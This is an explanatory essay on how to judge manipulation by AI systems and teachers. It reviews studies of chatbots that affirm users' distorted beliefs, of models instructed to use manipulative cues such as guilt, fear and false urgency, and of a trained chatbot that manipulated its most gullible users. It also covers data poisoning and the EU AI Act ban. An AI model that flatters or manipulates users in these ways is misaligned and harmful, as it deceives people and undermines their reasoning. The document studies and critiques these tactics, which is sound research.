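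Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows all this, so they mostly measured the *potential* for such distortion. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort someone's view of reality if Claude confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information.

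A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and rated 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, the chatbot enthusiastically agreed with what the user already suspected more often than it invented facts, which was rare. After the chatbot agreed, the user asked for more.

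To study user approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. A conversation with a thumbs-up is therefore more likely than average to be one that could distort someone's beliefs, though most conversations with a thumbs-up are harmless.

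Ratings were below average when users seemed to have made a value judgment or taken an action that wasn't really their own. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers recognised such cases partly by users' expressions of regret, and people who felt none would have been harder to detect.

The ratings also covered whole conversations and came only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The study still shows that high ratings are poor evidence that a chatbot left someone's beliefs undistorted, which matters for developers who train on user feedback.

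### How far corrections worked

After each misleading conversation, Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. By the earlier measure, dependence on concealment was 19.2/13.4, or about 143%. This measure can exceed 100% because the second chatbot argued against the theory as well as revealing the deception.

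This result is good for the participants, but it isn't enough to test correctability. People moved about 13 points towards the first chatbot's view and then 19 points towards the second's, as they would if they tended to believe whichever chatbot spoke last. The credulous pupil described earlier, who gives up true beliefs as readily as false ones, would also do well in this experiment.

In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also talked to the correcting chatbot, and they kept their new doubts. So a second conversation doesn't simply return people to their original opinion. But in both groups, the correcting chatbot was instructed to rebut false claims. To find out whether people can tell a good correction from a bad one, researchers would have to give some of them an accurate case first and then a false "correction".

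The fourth experiment also suggests that people were cautious about beliefs they had picked up from a misleading chatbot. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After the misleading conversations, it rose by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may have held the new beliefs tentatively or worried about looking foolish.

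These corrections came within minutes, and effects measured so soon may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their political conversations, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. People may have forgotten good arguments along with bad ones, so the decline doesn't show that they had corrected anything.

Correcting false beliefs is harder when little evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A debunking chatbot lowered participants' belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did. It also lowered belief more than a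 list of the known facts did.

In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often urged caution, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. It also argued for a more modest conclusion, that people should be less sure of the theory. The evidence can support that conclusion even if the theory later turns out to be true. Findings are mixed on whether such conversations make people more careful about later events.

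### Counting manipulative tactics

The studies described so far measured beliefs, claims and approval. In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation itself in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, which is close to the idea of bypassing. They hold that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails to change their minds, so they measured the chatbot's tactics separately from the effects of those tactics.

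They counted eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. One version was told to use manipulative cues, while the other was told only to pursue the goal without deceiving people or inventing misinformation.

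In the policy conversations, a language model found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Both versions changed opinions about policy more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

In the investment task, the extra instructions made the chatbot better at strengthening a preference people already had, but not at reversing one. In the supplement task, they made it better at getting people to switch sides. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

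Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict success. Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned others or made participants doubt their surroundings. But the researchers didn't assign individual cues at random. If the chatbot appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting, these appeals would look ineffective even if they helped persuade people.

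Counting cues is useful for comparing versions of a chatbot, but it isn't enough to apply the rational-channel test. A frightening message can be accurate, as health warnings often are, and a chatbot could list only the favourable facts about a fund without using any of the eight cues. The version that wasn't instructed to use the cues still had a hidden goal, so Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation partly by covertness, might well object to both versions.

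Researchers could test whether a cue bypasses people's reasoning by adding or removing only that cue in otherwise identical messages, some supporting true conclusions and some supporting false ones. If the cue increased people's confidence in true and false conclusions equally, it would be changing their beliefs without helping them tell which conclusions were true.

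## Combining the tests into one judgment

The tests often give different results for the same influence. The table applies all four tests and the disclosure test to six cases from earlier sections, assuming that the vivid teacher's hypothesis is true and that the landlord's lease allows only dogs.

| Case | Truth | Endorsement | Rational channel | Incentives | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
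| Two examples that locate a cut-off | Pass: the belief and both labels are right | Probable pass: they save her a lot of work | Pass: only cut-offs between the two examples fit | Unknown: it depends how he chose the target | Pass: the labels prove as much whoever picked them |
| False label that offsets a bias | Split: true slope, false number | Split: she may like the result and resent the lie | Split: she weighs the number as evidence, but it is false | Pass: he wants her to be right | Partial pass: half the effect remains |
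| Favourable results told vividly | Pass: the hypothesis and the results are true | Unknown: she may resent the push | Fail: her average belief drifts upwards | Unknown: it depends why he is one-sided | Partial pass: about half the effect remains |
| Landlord who gives a true example | Pass: dogs are allowed and cats are not | Probable fail: he would have said it anyway | Fail: her average belief drifts his way | Fail: he gains whatever the lease allows | Fail: none of the effect remains |
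| Data poisoner and spam filter | Fail: the filter learns to accept spam | Fail, if we ask the filter's owner | Unclear: the filter follows its own rule | Fail: he gains when the filter is wrong | Fail: the owner would delete the messages |
| Bob and the conspiracy videos | Unknown: the model leaves this out | Split: the earlier Bob objects, the later one approves | Unknown: the model leaves this out | Fail: the system gains whatever the truth is | Unclear: once converted, he may not mind |

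The two partial passes come from the measure of dependence on concealment. The learner with a bias against steep slopes starts with an estimate of 0 for the slope, and the false label raises it to 2, which is correct. If the teacher then admits that the real value was 2 rather than 4, and she only corrects the number, her estimate falls to 1. She keeps the right answer only if she also works out why he changed the number. The learner who heard a vivid favourable result went from 50% to 69%, and would be at 60% if she knew about the vividness and could allow for it.

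The landlord passes the truth test and fails the rest, so someone who relied on truth alone would clear the landlord. The teacher with the false label clearly passes only the incentives test, but would be cleared by someone who relied on that test alone. Even the data poisoner does not clearly fail every test, because the spam filter applies its learning rule correctly throughout.

### Requiring every test

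The strictest rule counts an influence as manipulation if it fails any one of the tests. Some philosophers similarly define manipulation as a list of faults joined by "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early example from 1978, in which Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deceiving her or by playing on a supposed weakness.

The best argument for this rule is that the tests tend to miss different cases. Suppose each of the five misses 30% of manipulative lessons, and their mistakes are independent. Only about one manipulative lesson in 400 would then pass all five. In practice the protection is weaker, because the mistakes are not independent. A thoroughly deceived learner may both endorse the process and keep the belief after disclosure.

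But mistakes about good lessons accumulate too. If each test wrongly rejected 10% of them, again independently, 41% would fail at least one. The rule also has to cover cases where nobody knows the answer to a test. If an unknown counts as a failure, even the two-example lesson fails until we learn why the teacher chose that target. Six-year-old Anna's lesson also fails, because she can't meaningfully endorse the way her school teaches multiplication. Another objection, a theoretical one from the encyclopedia, is that joining two kinds of influence with "or" does not explain why both are manipulation.

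A more lenient rule calls an influence manipulation only if it has several faults at once. In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against what the person would presumably want. The teacher with the false label deceives the learner, but the learner wanted the right slope, so the rule might not count this as manipulation. It doesn't count nagging either, since nagging needn't deceive anyone. The rule protects good teachers, but it also clears a manipulator who avoids just one of the faults.

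Inon offers a sensible way to limit the drawbacks of a strict rule. His working definition of manipulation covers any influence that involves deception, trickery, subversion of rationality, pressure or a failure to track reasons, but he treats manipulation as something to assess rather than condemn. In one of his examples, a couple drove the long way home from the grandparents' house so that their toddler would fall asleep. Inon calls this manipulation but sees nothing objectionable in it. On this approach, a failed test is a reason to examine a lesson more closely, and the 41% of good lessons that fail one should be explained rather than banned.

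### A cluster with no necessary feature

The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no list of conditions can define manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she linked it to features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but held that none of them is necessary or sufficient.

Shlomo Cohen developed this approach in a 2025 book. He treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, meaning that we judge each case by how closely it resembles the clearest ones. An influence is more manipulative the more the influencer means to operate the person like a mechanism, intrudes on her mind, exploits her psychological weaknesses and conceals what he is doing. It also matters how unwanted the effects are and how far the influence departs from what people would expect in the situation. Since most of these features come in degrees,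 there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence.

This approach suits the vivid teacher. His lesson resembles an ordinary good one except for the five points he can expect to add to the learner's confidence, so "slightly manipulative" seems a fairer description than a plain yes or no. The approach also explains why people who agree about Iago disagree about nudges, which have some of the features to a modest degree.

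A drawback of this account is that two people can agree about every feature of a case and still reach different verdicts, because it has no rule for how much each feature counts. The false label will seem quite manipulative to someone who cares most about concealment, but hardly objectionable to someone who cares most about unwanted effects. A high score also doesn't mean that the influence was wrong. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since he counts as manipulation things like calming a person's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly.

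Cohen thinks "manipulation" partly means operating someone as a mechanism, so the data poisoner raises a further difficulty. A spam filter is a mechanism, and operating it as one doesn't disrespect it. The objection to poisoning its training data has to be about the people who rely on the filter.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on manipulation by AI systems, describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary: whether the system had an incentive to change the person, whether it intended to, whether the person was unaware of how it was trying to do so, and whether the influence harmed her.

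This scheme lets engineers work on each axis without first agreeing on a definition of manipulation. For example, they can change a system's incentives to influence people or explain to users how the system works. Carroll and colleagues expect both steps to help whether or not incentives and covertness belong in the definition.

The paper also describes problems with each axis. An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient for manipulation, as the previous sections showed, nor necessary, because a system with random settings has a tiny chance of behaving as manipulatively as possible. Intent is hard to establish. Henry Ashton, who co-wrote the paper, proposes that a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Checking the third condition requires knowing what the system predicts, and language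 models don't keep their predictions in an easily readable form. But if we ignore intent, we may count an accident as manipulation, such as a harmful message that a system sends only once while trying out actions at random.

Covertness needs a standard too. People may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is there at all, and it is unclear which of these matters. Carroll and colleagues still think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows but doesn't agree. None of these categories fits a parent whose teenager nags her for a phone, because she knows what is happening and dislikes it but is still free to refuse.

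Harm is the most contested axis, because people disagree about which changes in belief are harmful. Comparing a user's beliefs with those she would have held without the system doesn't settle this, because she might have become more politically extreme on her own, and the comparison would treat that outcome as harmless.

The axes also lack a truth test, which matters for the cases in the table. The teacher who locates the cut-off and the landlord both intend to change a belief, both gain if they succeed, and may both keep their methods to themselves. Carroll and colleagues' incentives axis measures whether the influencer gains from changing someone, but not whether the gain depends on that person being right. That leaves only the harm axis to separate the two cases, and a tenant who correctly concludes that cats are not allowed hasn't been harmed. The scheme would be more useful for judging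 teachers if the incentives test replaced the incentives axis.

### Judging the process and the outcome separately

Another approach is to judge the same influence separately for two kinds of harm. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, the wrong of undermining someone's ability to reason, from *outcome harm*, the damage that follows if the person changes their mind or behaviour against their own interests. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm but only sometimes outcome harm.

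Several disagreements in the table look less puzzling once we separate process from outcome. The false label and the vivid telling of a true hypothesis both have a bad process and a good outcome. A sincere legal assistant who gives an outdated deadline has a good process and a bad outcome, and his client complains about the missed appeal rather than the way he spoke to her.

This approach gives no rule for weighing conflicting verdicts, as Plato's "noble lie" shows. In the *Republic*, Socrates proposes telling citizens that they were all born from the earth, so that they will defend their land and treat one another as brothers. Suppose the story worked and the citizens did live together more peacefully. We would then have one verdict against the lie and one in its favour. Someone who already knows how to weigh them has little need for separate verdicts, though separating them does show where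 a disagreement lies.

The process verdict also depends on a theory of what makes a process good. Akbulut and colleagues rely mainly on the rational-channel test, so their verdicts share its difficulties with emotion, framing and forgetful learners.

### Asking which feature is objectionable

Sophie Gibert, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that we can answer moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Anne Barnhill similarly suggests that, for many purposes in applied ethics, we should find the specific feature that made someone call an influence manipulative and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

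The main advantage of a specific complaint is that it usually suggests a remedy. The vivid teacher is vivid about only one side, so he should describe unfavourable results just as vividly. The learner might remember the number on the false label or pass it on, and the teacher could avoid this by using a correctly labelled example further along the scale. He can act on either complaint without deciding whether he is a manipulator.

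This approach can miss faults that arise from a combination. The landlord gives a true example, prefers tenants without cats, and doesn't mention his preference. None of these is objectionable by itself. The tenant objects that his preference determined his choice of example while she assumed it hadn't. We have to know what to look for to find this fault, and the disclosure and incentives tests help us know that.

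This last approach seems the best of the five for someone planning a lesson, who can use the tests as a checklist. A regulator who can impose fines needs a clearer standard. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept of manipulation precisely, but he thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against it, provided the definition identifies the forms that governments should regulate.

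### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, *Prohibited AI practices*, contains such a definition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment increased the number of prohibitions from eight to ten and rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on manipulation remains.

The ban applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that meets all of these conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

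The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain why the law requires so much. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the Commission wants the ban read narrowly. However, the announcement *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

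The table shows which criterion each part of the rule uses and how it might apply to a tutoring system. The last row covers a separate ban in the same article on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The tutoring examples are illustrations, not decided cases.

| Part of the rule | Criterion | A tutoring system that might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques | Disclosure: the person cannot notice the influence | It flashes messages too briefly for a pupil to see |
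| Purposefully manipulative techniques | Rational channel | It plays on a pupil's anxiety to keep her subscribed |
| Deceptive techniques | Truth of the evidence | It invents poor test results to sell extra lessons |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Rational channel, judged by aim or effect | It leads her parents to buy lessons they would otherwise have refused |
| Significant harm | Outcome, which none of the four tests measures | The lessons put the family into serious debt |
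| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | The learner's limited capacity, together with distorted behaviour and significant harm | It uses unpredictable rewards that make a child play compulsively and lose sleep |

Manipulation doesn't require intent. The European Commission points out that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone wanting it to. A tutoring company therefore couldn't defend itself just by saying it only meant to improve its ratings. If the manipulative behaviour was incidental, though, the company may not be at fault, as long as it took suitable precautions.

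The guidelines use all the tests in the first table to distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. They describe persuasion as giving people accurate information, appealing transparently to reason and emotion, leaving people free to choose, and serving the interests of both sides. But manipulation is banned only if it is likely to cause significant harm. One example the Commission places outside the ban is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission judges that the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting.

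That chatbot is much like the teacher who hypnotises a class into believing that smoking causes cancer, whose students would probably be furious. The Commission handles cases where people agree beforehand better. It describes a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques and concludes that the program doesn't manipulate its users if it is open about those techniques and people freely choose to use it. This is the version of the endorsement test that requires consent beforehand. By that test, the smoking chatbot wouldn't be manipulative either if its users had known about its methods.

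If AI systems had done what the influencers in the first table did, the ban would probably cover at most Bob's videos, and only if they were likely to lead to significant harm. A tutor that gave a pupil one false number to correct her estimate would be deceiving her, but not harming her enough for the ban to apply. The ban doesn't cover the spam filter because the clause protects people.

### Lessons whose effects come later

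The ban refers to behaviour, which fits education poorly because the immediate effect of teaching is often only a belief. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) raised a similar objection to a June 2023 draft. It argued that the law should also cover preferences, because a system could change what people prefer now and so cause harmful behaviour much later. The final text still refers only to behaviour.

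The Commission's guidelines partly answer this objection. They treat effects on how people form opinions and beliefs as part of impaired decision-making, and they don't require harm to follow immediately. Suppose a tutoring system convinces a girl that she will never be good at mathematics, and three years later she drops the subject. The delay alone wouldn't put the case outside the ban. But an authority would have to show that the system used a prohibited technique, that this probably influenced her choice, and that dropping mathematics did her significant harm. The last two would be hard to show because her decision could have had so many other causes.

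Franklin and colleagues also wanted the law to define an informed decision. Their definition requires the person to understand the choice, have accurate information, be free from manipulation and understand how the AI system is influencing her. This description seems right, but using it to define manipulation would be circular, because the Act identifies manipulation partly by its effect on informed decisions. The Commission avoids this by describing an informed decision in terms of what the person knows, including her options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on her.

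When authorities assess a system such as an AI tutor, they normally ask how its techniques would affect the average person in the group it targets. That test would miss a chatbot that gives 98% of its users good advice and manipulates only the most gullible 2%, as one did in the training experiments described earlier. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider particular individuals when a system tailors its influence closely to each person.

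The guidelines are also lenient about a system that incidentally makes things up, if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. But this leniency may not apply in sensitive contexts, including education, health and elections, if serious harm is likely. It may therefore cover a general chatbot that invents a historical date but not a product sold to schools that does the same.

### What a developer can check before release

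A law based on harm is of limited use to a developer deciding whether to release a tutoring system that no pupil has used yet. The developer can observe what the model does but can only estimate what will happen to the people who talk to it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind give this as a reason to judge the process as well as the harm. They add that an effect too small to count as significant harm to any one person may still matter when a system influences a whole society.

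The two standards would treat some tutoring systems differently. Suppose a tutor falsely tells a boy that everyone else in his class has finished the exercise, and he finishes it too. Article 5 would not prohibit this, because the boy has come to no significant harm. Under DeepMind's approach, the message counts against the model even if the boy ignores it, because pressure to conform is one of the eight manipulative cues.

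However, the list of cues is narrower than the definition behind it. Akbulut and colleagues' definition includes misrepresenting information to get around someone's reasoning, but a tutor that quietly reports 4 instead of 2 uses no guilt, fear, false promise or social pressure. A developer who only counted the cues would probably miss it. Testers would have to compare the tutor's examples with the correct values to catch it, which is easy in arithmetic and much harder in history or politics.
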